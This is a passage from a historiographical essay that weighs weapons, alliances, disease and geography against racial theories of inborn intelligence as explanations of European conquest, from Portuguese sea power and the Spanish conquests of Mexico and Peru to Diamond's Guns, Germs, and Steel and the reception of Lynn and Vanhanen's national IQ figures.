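The disagreement over sea power is narrower than it first appears. Sharman (2019), in *Power and Profit at Sea*, accepts that Europeans had a technical capacity and a cultural inclination to control the seas that the eastern empires lacked. He adds, in *Gunboat Diplomacy*, that non-European powers with equivalent technology almost never used large-scale naval force for commercial gain. Bahadur Shah, sultan of Gujarat from 1526, supposedly remarked that wars at sea were merchants' business and did not affect the honour of kings. He had good reason to think so, since most of his revenue came from land.

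When a large Asian state did fight for its own waters, the Portuguese could lose. Chinese fleets with many more ships drove them from the coast near Canton in 1521 and again in 1522. The Portuguese later settled at Macau with Chinese officials' permission and paid rent.

Sharman has the better case about land warfare in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The Portuguese held a string of ports but never conquered a large Asian state. Hoffman dates the general European lead in weapons and tactics to the late seventeenth century at the latest, about a hundred years earlier than Sharman does. But he acknowledges recent work by the historian Tonio Andrade, which suggests that in 1700 European warships were probably better than Chinese ones but European infantry drill was not. Both Hoffman and Sharman can explain the Portuguese successes without a difference in intelligence, and an explanation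 that relies on one has trouble accounting for the defeats Sharman lists.

### Do better weapons mean better minds?

A racial theorist can still admit that machine guns won at Omdurman and argue that only a gifted race could have invented them.

The history of gunpowder makes it hard to maintain that Europe's military lead came from inborn intelligence. Chinese alchemists may have known of gunpowder as early as the ninth century, according to Subrahmanyam and Parker, and a Chinese military treatise of 1044 covers its use in war. Infantry volley fire, which Parker counts among the main elements of Europe's military revolution, also appeared first in China. Hoffman dates it to the late fourteenth century in China, perhaps the 1570s in Japan, and the 1590s in Europe. If military invention measured inborn intelligence, the Chinese would have been ahead of Europeans in 1400 and behind them in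 1800, and four centuries is too short a time for natural selection to have reversed the order.

Other peoples also adopted guns very quickly once they had a use for them. Firearms were in use in western India by the 1490s, before any Portuguese ship arrived. In 1519 Babur, who later founded the Mughal empire, brought matchlocks against Bajaur, on what is now Pakistan's border with Afghanistan. The defenders laughed at the noise and made obscene gestures. Babur's men shot eight or ten of the defenders in a day, and after that nobody would put his head above the wall. Within a decade or so of Babur's victory at Panipat in 1526, guns were common in the armies of northern India.

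Babur's memoirs describe how his gun-founder, Ali Quli, cast a large mortar that year. Ali Quli built eight furnaces around the mould, but the metal stopped flowing before the mould was full, and he was so distressed that he nearly threw himself into the molten bronze. When the casting cooled, the barrel was flawless. Another of his guns burst the first time it was fired. European founders learned their trade through similar trial and error.

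Japan is an even clearer case. Portuguese traders brought matchlocks there in 1543, during a long civil war, and within a few decades Japanese smiths had made thousands. The Tokugawa shoguns ended the wars in the early seventeenth century, and Japanese guns then changed little for more than 200 years, as Hoffman's model predicts for a country at peace. Anyone who credits inborn ability has to explain why the Japanese were quick to develop guns in 1570, slow in 1800 and quick again by the time they defeated Russia.

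Hoffman found that early modern European agriculture had highly competitive markets and almost no growth in productivity, while European weapons were improving fast. This counts against the racial theorist's best answer, which is that an alchemist can stumble on gunpowder and a good craftsman can copy a musket, but only unusual intelligence can improve weapons steadily for centuries. If Europeans had been more intelligent in general, their harvests should have risen too. Farming may simply have been harder to improve, since a farmer gets only one harvest a year to learn from. But that explanation depends on the opportunities to learn, and a theorist who accepts it for European farmers must also accept it for Chinese gunners who spent generations at peace.

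## Local allies and Indigenous records in histories of the Spanish conquest, from 1959

Hoffman argued that Indigenous peoples joined Cortés because his weapons made him a useful partner. To test that claim, historians needed to know what the allies wanted, but for a long time they relied mostly on Spanish accounts. Prescott recognized in 1843 that Indigenous people had done much of the conquering, but he still centered his history on Cortés. Since 1959, historians who use Indigenous accounts have gradually shifted from asking how a few Spaniards beat an empire to asking who fought whom and why.

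### Accounts from inside Tenochtitlan

In 1959 the Mexican historian Miguel León-Portilla published *Visión de los vencidos* ("The Vision of the Vanquished"), a collection of Indigenous accounts of the war. The priest Ángel María Garibay had translated many of them from Nahuatl into Spanish. The English edition, *The Broken Spears*, appeared in 1962 and described the hunger and grief in the besieged city to readers who had known only the conquerors' memoirs.

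Its best-known passages come from Book Twelve of the Florentine Codex, a survey of Nahua life that the Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with Nahua assistants. In the 1550s the assistants interviewed old men who remembered the war. The men described comets and other omens, and said that the Aztec ruler Moctezuma had taken the Spaniards for gods and wanted to run away and hide.

James Lockhart, an American historian, noticed that Book Twelve of the Florentine Codex reads like two separate documents. The story is full of portents until the Spaniards massacre dancers at a festival in Tenochtitlan, and after that it resembles a military record. Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, explains that the old men who gave the account had probably fought in the later battles as young warriors. But they had never sat in Moctezuma's council, and his closest advisers had died in the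 war.

Lockhart relied less on chronicles than on the wills, land sales, petitions and council minutes that Nahuas wrote in their own language from the 1540s, using the Roman alphabet. In *The Nahuas after the Conquest* (1992) he showed that they still gave their loyalty to the *altepetl*, a local state with its own ruler and territory, and rarely thought of themselves as Indians. By the 1550s they were carrying on with their ordinary affairs and seeking advantages for their towns. Hardly any such documents survive from the previous 25 years, but Lockhart thought it very unlikely that the same people had spent that time in helpless amazement at the Spaniards.

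This is indirect evidence, since people can recover from a shock. Kellogg (2003), in *Encountering People, Creating Texts*, adds that Lockhart's school studied translation and changes in the language more closely than why Nahuas wrote each document. Huber and Schwaller point out in *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma* (2025) that Nahuas wrote all their surviving texts about the war after it ended, under Spanish rule, so their reasons for writing matter.

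### Todorov on signs

The Bulgarian-French critic Tzvetan Todorov took Moctezuma's paralysis largely as fact. In *The Conquest of America* (1982), he argued that the Spaniards won because they had a better command of signs, by which he meant language, omens, gestures and anything else that people interpret. According to Castany Prado's *Una sinopsis de La conquista de América* (2021), he also considered steel, guns, smallpox and Moctezuma's hesitation, and he described Cortés's force as a Tlaxcalan army that often had ten Spanish horsemen to ten thousand Indian foot soldiers.

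In Todorov's view, when something new happened, the Aztecs looked for its meaning in omens, the calendar and precedent, while the Spaniards wanted to know what to do. He thought the Aztecs could gather information about neighbours such as the Tlaxcalans well enough, but the Spaniards fitted none of their categories for human beings, so Moctezuma consulted diviners and took the strangers for gods. Cortés began by looking for interpreters and information. He learned that the Aztecs' subjects resented them, and he tried to control what Indians believed about him, for instance by hiding the bodies of dead horses.

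Todorov denied that the Indians were naturally inferior, and observed that they had learned the Spaniards' language rather than the other way round. He accepted that the Spaniards' decisive advantage was mental but rejected the claim that they had inherited it. Montesquieu had already attributed the conquest to a mental advantage in the eighteenth century. Todorov's *The Morality of Conquest* quotes him as writing that Cortés could never have destroyed Mexico if a Descartes had arrived a hundred years earlier and taught the Mexicans that natural events follow laws.

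Todorov compared three peoples to support his case. He thought that the Incas, who kept records on knotted cords, believed most firmly that the Spaniards were divine, while the Aztecs, who had a more developed script, believed it only at first, and the Maya never did. According to Castany Prado, Todorov treated writing as a measure of how far mental structures had evolved. That comes close to ranking peoples by mind, even if the ranking is not hereditary. Three cases are also too few to establish a pattern.

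Todorov's account of the omens has a more serious problem. He accepted that Indians had made them up after their defeat, yet he also wrote that these prophecies had paralysed people and weakened their resistance, which was impossible if the prophecies did not yet exist.

The Australian historian Inga Clendinnen answered Todorov in essays published in 1990 and 1991. She thought that Cortés understood the Aztecs much less well than his letters suggest. Moctezuma sent him gold and fine cloth to display wealth and power, but Cortés took the gifts as signs of weakness. During the siege he wanted to capture Tenochtitlan intact and kept offering terms, but the starving defenders refused them. He could not understand why, and he ended up demolishing the city.

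Clendinnen also studied the Aztec warriors and found, in Townsend's summary, that they respected the Spaniards' horses but despised the men. Given the chance, the warriors usually killed a Spaniard with a blow to the back of the head, as they did criminals, and they sacrificed captives mainly to terrify other Spaniards close enough to watch. Clendinnen found no evidence that they let omens or astrology determine how they fought when the Spaniards returned to take the city. If she is right, Todorov's explanation fails for the part of the war that decided the outcome. By 2003 Kellogg thought Todorov's descriptions of the Indians had come to look more ethnocentric, though his readings of the Spanish friars had kept their value.

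### The legend of the white gods

Townsend argues that people after the conquest put together the familiar story that Moctezuma mistook Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl. In that story, Quetzalcoatl had disappeared into the east and promised to return in a certain year, and Cortés landed in that year. Cortés never wrote that anyone had taken him for a god, although he had good reason to boast. His former chaplain, Francisco López de Gómara, who had never been to the Americas, was one of the first to make the claim in print, in 1552.

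The anthropologist Susan Gillespie examined every sixteenth-century text in which Quetzalcoatl appears and found no myth of his departure or return that dated from before the conquest. Early colonial writers told of a human hero who went into exile, and at first they did not call him Quetzalcoatl. Sahagún's version of the 1560s was the first to combine the elements of the story. Even there the dates are inconsistent, because the Aztecs take an earlier explorer, Juan de Grijalva, for Quetzalcoatl in 1518, a year before the prophesied return.

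Nahuas called the Spaniards *teotl*, which sixteenth-century dictionaries translate as "god". Townsend thinks the word also covered powerful, capricious beings and people who impersonated gods in ceremonies. Nahuas normally identified a stranger by home town or social role, and the Spaniards had neither in the world Nahuas knew. Bernal Díaz wrote, as a joke and as an example of Cortés's cunning, that Cortés sent some Indian allies an old musketeer with one eye, a lame leg and a badly scarred face. The allies announced him as a *teotl* who would kill their enemies. The story makes more sense if the allies expected a dangerous sorcerer than if they expected a god.

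Sahagún's assistants came from noble and priestly families, whom other Nahuas could blame for not having foreseen the invasion. Townsend conjectures that the assistants therefore had a motive to accept the legend, since a prophecy gave their fathers and grandfathers an excuse. The dates of the texts do not depend on this conjecture.

Moctezuma's recorded actions were practical. After a Spanish ship appeared in 1517, he posted lookouts on the coast. When Cortés landed, Moctezuma sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats, and his messengers then followed the Spaniards from town to town. Townsend believes Moctezuma let the Spaniards into the city because he knew they won battles in open country, and because a costly fight near the capital would have encouraged his subjects to revolt.

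His warriors studied the Spaniards' weapons too. They made extra-long spears to reach horsemen, and steered their canoes in zigzags so that gunners could not aim at them. They sank a captured cannon in the lake because they could not use it and did not want the Spaniards to get it back. The Spaniards built a catapult that dropped its stone almost straight down, and Nahuas remembered the builders arguing and jabbing their fingers in one another's faces.

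### Restall and the myth of superiority

In the 1990s Lockhart's students and other scholars began what one of them, Matthew Restall, named the New Conquest History. It uses Indigenous-language and local records to retell the Spanish conquests with Indigenous people as central actors. Its most widely read book is Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). Dyck (2024) explains in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* that three of the myths concern the conquistadors. Restall argued that the conquistadors were not a handful of great men, that they were free agents rather than the king's soldiers, and that many were African and far more were Indigenous. He also denied that Spain had quickly completed the conquest, that Indigenous societies had fallen apart, and that skill in communication or writing had decided the outcome.

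The seventh myth Restall examined is Spanish superiority. He started with the conquistadors' own explanation, that God had favoured them. SuperSummary's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* notes that they told miracle stories to prove it. Restall then rejected explanations that blame the defeated, such as Moctezuma's supposed cowardice and the belief in white gods, along with Todorov's argument about signs. He also thought historians had exaggerated the importance of guns and horses. Guns were few, slow to load and useless with wet powder, and Cortés had only fifteen horses when he marched inland.

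Restall instead attributed the conquest to epidemic disease, Indigenous disunity and Spanish steel, by which he meant mainly the sword. In an extract on the blog Far Outliers (2012), he explains that the sword was just long enough to reach an enemy who had no similar weapon, and that Pizarro preferred to fight on foot because he could handle his better that way. Restall thought that expeditions like those of Cortés and Pizarro would probably have failed if any one of the three causes had been missing. He also gave some weight to the fact that defenders, with fields and families nearby, had more reason to make terms than invaders far from home.

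The Spaniards did not need superior intelligence to benefit from smallpox, which they brought unintentionally, from disunity among Indigenous peoples that existed before they arrived, or from swords that smiths in Europe had made.

Townsend gives technology more weight than Restall does. She counts ships, armour, horses and printed books as well as swords, and believes that if Cortés had failed, a later expedition would have succeeded. They disagree less than it seems, because Restall was considering particular expeditions and Townsend the long run. But she goes too far in calling the outcome inevitable. She lists Hernando de Soto's invasion of what is now the south-eastern United States among the Spanish successes, but de Soto died there in 1542 and his surviving men left without founding a colony.

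In *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a reviewer for Times Higher Education complained that few of Restall's readers would admit to thinking Indians inherently inferior, so he sometimes had to attack comic-book stereotypes. This criticism is fair where Restall attacks the crude racial claim, but less fair to his chapter on superiority as a whole, because educated readers still took the story of the white gods seriously and Todorov's book was influential.

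### Tlaxcala, Texcoco and the siege of 1521

Tlaxcala was an independent state that Aztec territory almost surrounded, and Aztec blockades had long kept its people short of salt and cotton. In September 1519 the Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards for about two weeks before making peace. They did so because they could not keep fighting a second powerful enemy and because Cortés was burning their villages. He wrote that he burned more than ten, one of them with over three thousand houses, when no warriors were there to defend them.

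The Tlaxcalans had to decide again whether to support Cortés in the summer of 1520, after the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan. Between four and six hundred Spaniards had died, along with at least a thousand Tlaxcalans, and the survivors would have been easy to kill. Some Tlaxcalan leaders wanted to accept an Aztec offer of peace, but most stayed with Cortés. Tlaxcalans later maintained that he had promised them a share of the spoils and freedom from tribute. The crown granted them privileges, which it did not always honour.

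Texcoco was a more surprising ally, because it was one of the three cities that ruled the Aztec empire. Its royal family had been divided since 1515, when the king died and Moctezuma supported one of the king's sons against another, Ixtlilxochitl, who rebelled. Ixtlilxochitl joined Cortés and brought thousands of warriors. The city also gave the Spaniards a base beside the lake. Cortés reported that 8,000 local labourers a day worked for fifty days on the canal through which he launched his armed galleys. Much of what historians know about Ixtlilxochitl comes from a descendant who wanted to prove the family's services to Spain, so they have to discount the descendant's larger claims.

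On 28 April 1521 Cortés counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and about 700 foot soldiers, or 904 Spaniards. Nobody made a similar count of the allies, and the estimates vary widely:

| Writer | Allies at the siege | Allies per Spaniard |
|---|---|---|
| Bernal Díaz, for the start | About 24,000 | 27 |
| Cortés, for the start | About 75,000 | 83 |
| Cortés, for the last weeks | More than 150,000 | 166 |
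| López de Gómara | 200,000 | 221 |

The higher figures may include porters and labourers, and it would have been hard to feed so many people. But even by the lowest estimate, Spaniards made up less than 4 per cent of the force. Publishers Weekly's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes the conquest as in many respects "a civil war between natives". The phrase fits Texcoco better than Tlaxcala, because Tlaxcala had never belonged to the empire.

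The allies could also leave, and many did after a defeat in which the Aztecs captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards. The usual explanation for their return is that Aztec priests had promised a victory within eight days and it did not come. Townsend points out that in Cortés's letter the allies come back immediately after a ship brings more powder and crossbows. This supports Hoffman's view that they were judging the Spaniards' military prospects, although the order of events in a letter does not prove what caused them. Townsend agrees that the Spaniards would have starved or been overwhelmed without the allies.

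### Indigenous conquerors in Guatemala

Many allies went on fighting after Tenochtitlan fell. *Indian Conquistadors* (2007), edited by Laura Matthew and Michel Oudijk, collects research on the Nahuas, Zapotecs and others who served across Mexico and Central America as fighters, scouts, porters and settlers. Huber and Schwaller call the book pathbreaking. Its contributors argued that the campaigns followed older Mesoamerican practice, in which each newly allied town supplied warriors for the next war.

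One of their sources is a large painted cloth from Quauhquechollan, a Nahua town in what is now the Mexican state of Puebla. It records the town's part in invading Guatemala under Jorge de Alvarado in 1527. The painters presented their own people as conquerors, giving their warriors white skin, like the Spaniards, and the Maya enemy brown skin. Petitions to the king are similar in tone. In one from 1563, the lords of Xochimilco, south of Tenochtitlan, claimed to have supplied 2,500 men for the wars in Guatemala and Honduras.

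People asking for rewards had good reason to exaggerate, and some invented whole careers. Robert Haskett, in a chapter of Huber and Schwaller's book, traces stories about Zacarías de Santiago, a Tlaxcalan noble who visited the Spanish court in 1584. Later documents falsely described him as a conquistador who had welcomed Cortés in 1519. But Spaniards who wanted the credit for themselves also mentioned the Indigenous armies, so the evidence for those armies does not come from petitions alone.

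George Lovell writes in *Death in the Snow* (2022) that Tlaxcalans and other Nahuas far outnumbered the Spaniards in the conquest of Guatemala. Dyck reports that Lovell, Christopher Lutz and Wendy Kramer had already concluded, in *Strike Fear in the Land* (2020), that this conquest was at least as much an Indigenous enterprise as a Spanish one. The Kaqchikel Maya first helped Pedro de Alvarado against their K'iche' rivals, then rebelled against him. Town council records that scholars had believed lost show that the Kaqchikel king Cahí Ymox led a second uprising between 1533 and 1535.

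### Peru after the Inca civil war

Pizarro arrived in Peru as Atahualpa was winning a war against his half-brother Huascar for the Inca throne. At Cajamarca in November 1532, the Spaniards invited Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed his lightly armed attendants and took him prisoner. No large allied army helped them, so alliances cannot explain this victory, though they explain much more of what followed. Huascar's supporters regarded Atahualpa's generals as the enemy, and many people in Cuzco welcomed the Spaniards into the city a year later.

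The Huanca of the Mantaro valley, in the central highlands, also had a grievance against the Incas, who had conquered them in the fifteenth century. Atahualpa's army had since punished them for siding with Huascar, and they joined Pizarro in 1533. In the early 1970s the Peruvian historian Waldemar Espinoza Soriano published the claims that Huanca lords had submitted to Spanish officials around 1560. The lords had used knotted cords to recall the soldiers, porters, llamas and food they had supplied. Because they wanted compensation, they may have inflated some items, but the lists are so detailed that the lords are unlikely to have invented them entirely.

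These alliances mattered most in 1536, when Manco Inca, whom Pizarro had installed as ruler, turned against the Spaniards and besieged Cuzco. Fewer than 200 Spaniards held out with the help of Cañari and Chachapoya fighters and some of Manco's relatives. At Puruchuco, near Lima, archaeologists have excavated the remains of people who died violently, probably when Manco's forces attacked Lima that year. A few had wounds from guns or steel, but blunt weapons of the kind Andean soldiers carried probably caused most of the injuries.

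### Why the allies did not end up in control

A defender of the mental explanation can argue that Spain got the empire because the Spaniards outwitted their Indigenous allies, even if those allies did most of the fighting. On this view, the Tlaxcalans helped to destroy one overlord only to come under another, so perhaps they understood the situation less well than Cortés did.

Historians reply first that the allies had sensible aims of their own. Stefan Rinke, in *Conquistadors and Aztecs* (2023), treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war. According to Dyck, Rinke finds that some Nahuatl-speaking peoples lived better after the city fell, at least for a while. Most of these people were loyal to an *altepetl*, or city-state, so they had no common Indigenous cause to betray. Seeley had said much the same of Indian soldiers in British service. In the 2021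 edition of *Seven Myths*, Restall came to regret the term "native allies" because it puts the Spaniards at the centre, when it was often local leaders who made the alliances.

Spanish control also came slowly. Huber and Schwaller describe early colonial rule as fragile and inconsistent. In their book, Stephanie Wood finds little evidence in Nahuatl documents that Nahuas saw themselves as a conquered people. Spanish officials at first governed largely through local lords. By the time the officials demanded more, epidemics had killed much of the population, which nobody could have predicted in 1521.

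The allies also lacked information that the Spaniards had. Seven ships reached Mexico with men and supplies in mid-1520, and three more in early 1521, but the Tlaxcalans could not know how many more might follow. In July 1520 the German artist Albrecht Dürer admired Aztec treasure on show in Brussels, while, as Townsend points out, the Aztecs did not yet know what to call the Spaniards. Europeans owed this advantage to ships and printing. Anyone who attributes the allies' choice to lower intelligence would have to show that Spaniards with the same knowledge would have chosen better.

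Europeans made the same mistake at about the same time. In 1494 Ludovico Sforza of Milan encouraged the king of France to invade Italy and attack Naples, and within six years the next French king had taken Milan and imprisoned Ludovico. Nobody concludes from this that Italians were born less intelligent than the French.

Some recent historians are uneasy about explanations that rely on technology. In *Inca Apocalypse* (2020), Alan Covey calls the continuing stress on Spanish technical and social advantages "an uncomfortable legacy" of older racial histories (quoted in Dyck). Racial writers did use steel and guns as evidence of superior minds. That inference was wrong, but the weapons still affected the fighting. Covey answers these writers better with his examples of Incas who captured Spanish horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

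## Geography against heredity, 1997–2026

The Incas who captured Spanish horses had none of their own, because the wild horses of the Americas had died out some 10,000 years earlier. Jared Diamond, an American physiologist who had spent decades studying the birds of New Guinea, used facts like this to explain European conquest. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), he asked why one side had horses, steel and smallpox and the other did not. Like Lévi-Strauss, Diamond expected people to keep suspecting that the racial explanation was right until someone gave them a better one.

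### Yali's question

In July 1972 Diamond was walking along a beach in New Guinea, which Australia then governed, with a local politician named Yali. Yali asked why white people had developed so much cargo and brought it to New Guinea, while black people had so little. New Guineans used "cargo" to mean manufactured goods, from steel axes to umbrellas. Diamond had no answer at the time and later wrote the book as his reply.

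In *Yali's Question*, the anthropologists Errington and Gewertz agree with Diamond that Yali's poverty was not due to a lack of intelligence, but they think Diamond misunderstood the question. They think Yali was asking why white people had refused to treat New Guineans as equals. They also object that Diamond writes as if superior weapons had impelled people to conquer. They may well be right about Yali, and a theory of who was able to conquer does not explain why anyone chose to, but the question Diamond thought he heard still needs an answer.

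### From wild animals to Cajamarca

Diamond's answer runs from ultimate causes to proximate ones in four stages:

1. Eurasia had most of the wild plants and animals that people could domesticate, and its long east–west axis made it easy to pass them on, because places at the same latitude have similar day lengths and often similar climates.
2. Farmers and herders there produced more food than they ate, and stored it.
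3. The surplus fed large, settled populations, including rulers, soldiers, smiths and scribes who grew no food.
4. Those populations developed steel weapons, ocean-going ships, writing and strong states. They also caught more epidemic diseases, and the survivors were immune.

For the first stage Diamond counted the world's large plant-eating wild mammals, meaning those that weigh over 100 pounds:

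| Region | Candidate species | Domesticated |
|---|---|---|
| Eurasia, with North Africa | 72 | 13 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 51 | 0 |
| The Americas | 24 | 1 |
| Australia | 1 | 0 |

He found a similar imbalance in plants. Of the 56 wild grasses with the heaviest seeds, 32 grew in the Mediterranean climate of western Eurasia, where people first farmed wheat and barley.

A hereditarian could read the first table as a record of African failure, since zebras look much like horses. Diamond replied that Africans readily took up cattle and sheep once the animals reached them, and that Native Americans on the Great Plains became expert riders within a few generations. Europeans who later tried to domesticate zebras had little success. To be worth keeping, an animal has to eat cheap food, grow quickly, breed in captivity, tolerate people, stay calm in a pen and follow a leader, and failing any one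 of these rules it out. These cases are good evidence that the people were not the obstacle, but weaker evidence that zebras could never have been domesticated. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, was dangerous too, and nobody knows what several thousand years of selective breeding would have done to zebras.

Diamond traced the whole chain of causes behind Pizarro's capture of Atahualpa at Cajamarca. Atahualpa had an army of perhaps 80,000 camped nearby, but the Spaniards killed thousands of his attendants in the town square without losing a man.

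| What the Spaniards had | What it did | Where Diamond traced it |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | Riders broke up the crowd and ran down those who fled | Wild horses survived in Eurasia, where herders domesticated them |
| Steel swords and armour | Swords cut through quilted cloth, and armour stopped most blows from clubs | Food surpluses supported metalworkers, whose methods spread across Eurasia |
| Smallpox | It killed Atahualpa's father, in Diamond's account, and so set off the Inca civil war | Dense populations lived close to herds and picked up their diseases |
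| Ships | They carried the expedition down the coast from Panama | Large states could pay for shipbuilding and exploration |
| Writing | Spaniards had read how Cortés seized Moctezuma, while Atahualpa had heard nothing of Mexico | Writing arose in a few early farming regions and spread easily through Eurasia |

Some of these links are stronger than others. Specialists doubt that smallpox killed Atahualpa's father. Geneticists have found that measles descends from a cattle virus, as Diamond believed, but the closest relatives of smallpox infect camels and gerbils, and its ancestor probably came from rodents. Pizarro could not read, so he must have learned about Cortés by word of mouth. Atahualpa's ignorance of Mexico came more from the lack of regular contact between the Andes and Mesoamerica than from the lack of an alphabet. Horses and steel are the strongest links in the table. None of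 the links depends on Spaniards having been more intelligent than Incas, either when Pizarro captured Atahualpa or in the 10,000 years before.

Diamond's account of the Chatham Islands tests the inheritance of ability more directly. Polynesian farmers settled New Zealand, and some of their descendants, who became the Moriori, moved on to the Chathams, about 800 kilometres to the east. Their tropical crops would not grow there, so they became hunters and gatherers, lived in small groups and gave up war. In 1835 some 900 Māori sailed from New Zealand with guns, clubs and axes, and killed or enslaved the Moriori. The two peoples had shared ancestors only a few centuries earlier. The difference in food supply and the guns the Māori had bought from Europeans explain the result. Anyone who infers inborn intelligence from conquest would have to conclude instead that the Māori had become a more intelligent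 race in those few centuries.

### What historians and geographers rejected

The historian J. R. McNeill admired Diamond's book and assigned it to his students. In a review essay for the History Cooperative, he accepted Diamond's account of domesticable species, which he thought was new to historians. But he doubted that the power of Eurasian societies was much of a puzzle, because Eurasia has held about 80 per cent of humanity for at least 3,000 years. If the leading society in each of five periods were picked at random, in proportion to population, all five would be Eurasian about one time in three. Larger populations also compete more and exchange more diseases, which raises the odds further. Diamond argued vigorously against this on a panel with McNeill in January 2000. One fair reply is that Eurasia's population is large partly because of the farming Diamond was trying to explain.

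McNeill thought the harder question was why western Europe, and not China or India, came to dominate. Diamond argues in his last chapter that Europe's mountains and peninsulas kept it divided into rival states. Columbus could ask one court after another for ships, whereas a single Chinese emperor could end his country's ocean voyages, as one did in 1433. McNeill pointed out that India and the West African forest were also politically divided but did not conquer the world, and that Europe did not either in the eighth century, when it was at least as divided as it was later. Hoffman also rejected the argument, because China is more mountainous than Europe.

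McNeill went further and called it logically impossible to explain a temporary dominance by permanent conditions. That is slightly too strong, because an Atlantic coast is permanent but became far more valuable once people could build ships to cross the ocean. His point holds if he means that the coast can explain the timing only in combination with something that changed.

The geographer J. M. Blaut was much more hostile. In *Environmentalism and Eurocentrism* (1999), he accused Diamond of environmental determinism, the doctrine that the natural environment determines the course of history and culture affects only the details. Diamond had argued that Aboriginal Australians never took up farming because they had few suitable species and little contact with farmers. Blaut noted that only a narrow strait with stepping-stone islands separates northern Australia from the farmers of New Guinea.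 He thought Australians probably knew of farming and did without it because they already lived well enough. He also argued that the Khoi of the Cape of Good Hope remained herders because most of their land was too dry for crops.

Blaut also denied that crops have much trouble moving north and south. Native Americans grew maize from Peru to Canada, and Ethiopians grew wheat. These cases show that crops can adapt to new latitudes, but Diamond argued that adapting takes time. McNeill found him persuasive about maize, which spread slowly north from Mexico because it had to adjust to different day lengths.

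Blaut's criticism of Diamond's chapter on Europe is more damaging. He noted that the states that came to dominate the modern world lay mostly on the flat plain of northern Europe, where few natural barriers divide them. Diamond also listed a Greek, Jewish and Christian tradition of empirical inquiry among the more immediate causes of Europe's rise. Blaut replied that Chinese scholars had an equally developed tradition, and that the claim is hard to reconcile with Diamond's insistence that all peoples are equally creative. Diamond had moved from geography back towards the old praise of the European mind, although he did not claim that its qualities were inborn. Blaut agreed with him that intellect had nothing to do with which peoples farmed.

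### Testing the axes

McNeill thought the axis argument weak for animals. Shanghai, Lhasa, Delhi, Basra and Marrakesh lie near the same latitude but have very different climates, and cattle spread from south-west Asia to both Sweden and South Africa. Examples like these can support either side, so several researchers looked for a way to measure the effect.

Turchin, Adams and Hall (2006), in *East-West Orientation of Historical Empires and Modern States*, measured 62 large empires. Nearly 80 per cent were wider from east to west than from north to south, far more than chance would produce. The Mongol empire was about twice as wide from east to west as from north to south. The Inca empire, which followed the Andes, was about three times as long from north to south as it was wide, but it too stayed mostly within one ecological zone. The result suggests that rulers found it easier to expand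 into familiar environments, though the three researchers rejected ecological determinism. It offers little evidence about the continents, because the Inca empire is the only American one in the sample, and five of the seven African empires, including Mali and Axum, were also wider from east to west.

In 2012 David Laitin and colleagues found that more languages survive in regions that stretch north to south, which they took as a sign that culture spreads less easily there. In their abstract, they called this significant confirmation of Diamond's thesis. The geneticist Sohini Ramachandran also found that genetic differences between populations grow faster with distance in the Americas than in Eurasia. But she cautioned in Scientific American's *Copping a Latitude* that people can pass on a technology without having children together.

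Chira, Gray and Botero (2024), in *Geography is not destiny*, tested the idea more directly, in two parts. They first asked whether differences in climate hinder the spread of culture. They took 1,094 mainland societies from an ethnographic database, paired each with its nearest neighbours, and recorded whether the two shared a given practice, such as the main type of livestock or the way they built houses. They then computed the route between each pair along which temperature or rainfall changed least, and added up the changes along it. They ran 54 models, one for each practice, and allowed for common ancestry and for borrowing from other neighbours. Pairs with greater climatic barriers between them generally had less in common, as Diamond had supposed, but the difficulty of travel mattered more than climate.

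To test whether Eurasia had lower barriers than other continents, they then measured the routes leading out of 16 regions where people had independently domesticated plants or animals. The Eurasian regions did not consistently have lower barriers. The Fertile Crescent, from which Diamond thought farming had spread so easily, had some of the highest, because it is a well-watered area surrounded by deserts and mountains. Southern China had low rainfall barriers but not low terrain barriers. Eurasia also had no clear advantage under the climates reconstructed for 12,000, 8,000 and 4,000 years ago.

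Chira and her co-authors measured temperature, rainfall and terrain but not day length, the part of Diamond's argument that McNeill thought made the most sense. They also inferred how culture spread long ago from societies that ethnographers described in recent times. Despite these limits, the axes now look like the weakest part of Diamond's theory. The researchers did not test the supply of domesticable animals or the exposure to disease, which they counted among his least controversial ideas.

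### Diamond's own ranking

In his prologue Diamond suggested that New Guineans are probably superior to Westerners in inherited mental ability, a claim that resembles the ones he was writing against. He reasoned that for thousands of years most Europeans who died young had died of epidemics, which people with the right body chemistry were more likely to survive. New Guineans had died more often from murder, war, accidents and hunger, which intelligent people were more likely to escape. He added that Western children spend hours watching television, while New Guinean children talk and play.

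Diamond's evidence was his impression, formed over 33 years of fieldwork, that New Guineans were on average more alert and more interested in the world around them than Europeans. He had no test scores, no genetic data and no estimate of how much intelligence reduced a person's risk of dying by violence. Malaria killed many children in lowland New Guinea, and war and famine killed a great many Europeans, so even the contrast he drew between causes of death is doubtful. His ranking rests on no better evidence than that of Wallace, who used the same reasoning in 1864 to rank Europeans first, or Galton, who trusted the same kind of traveller's impression.

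Wallace used the idea of superior minds to explain why Europeans had spread. Diamond's explanation of conquest does not depend on his suggestion that New Guineans may be more intelligent than Europeans, and if that suggestion were true, it would be one more case in which the more intelligent people lost.

Diamond's book did give hereditarians an opening. Steve Sailer, an American journalist who attributes many racial differences to genes, gave it a mostly admiring review in *National Review* in 1997. Sailer (2014) reposted the review and picked out what he considered its most subversive sentence. It said that if the continents were as different as Diamond claimed, it was hard to believe that natural selection had not adapted people to them. Populations have adapted in some ways, such as to strong sunlight, high altitude and drinking milk as adults. But Sailer's argument, like Muller's in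 1952, gives no basis for ranking populations by intelligence.

### Lynn's national IQs

In *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002), the British psychologist Richard Lynn and the Finnish political scientist Tatu Vanhanen collected test results from 81 countries, set the British average at 100, and estimated averages for another 104 countries, mainly from their neighbours' results. They put East Asian countries at about 105 and most African countries south of the Sahara at about 70. Their figures correlated strongly with national income, and they concluded that intelligence was a major cause of wealth and that the differences in intelligence were partly genetic. Lynn explained these differences much as Wallace had, arguing that cold winters had favoured people who could plan ahead.

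Their supporters point out that the figures agree fairly well with international tests of school mathematics and science, so they cannot be pure noise, and that intelligence is substantially heritable within rich countries. Both statements can be true without supporting the conclusion. One would expect the figures to agree with school tests if they partly measured schooling.

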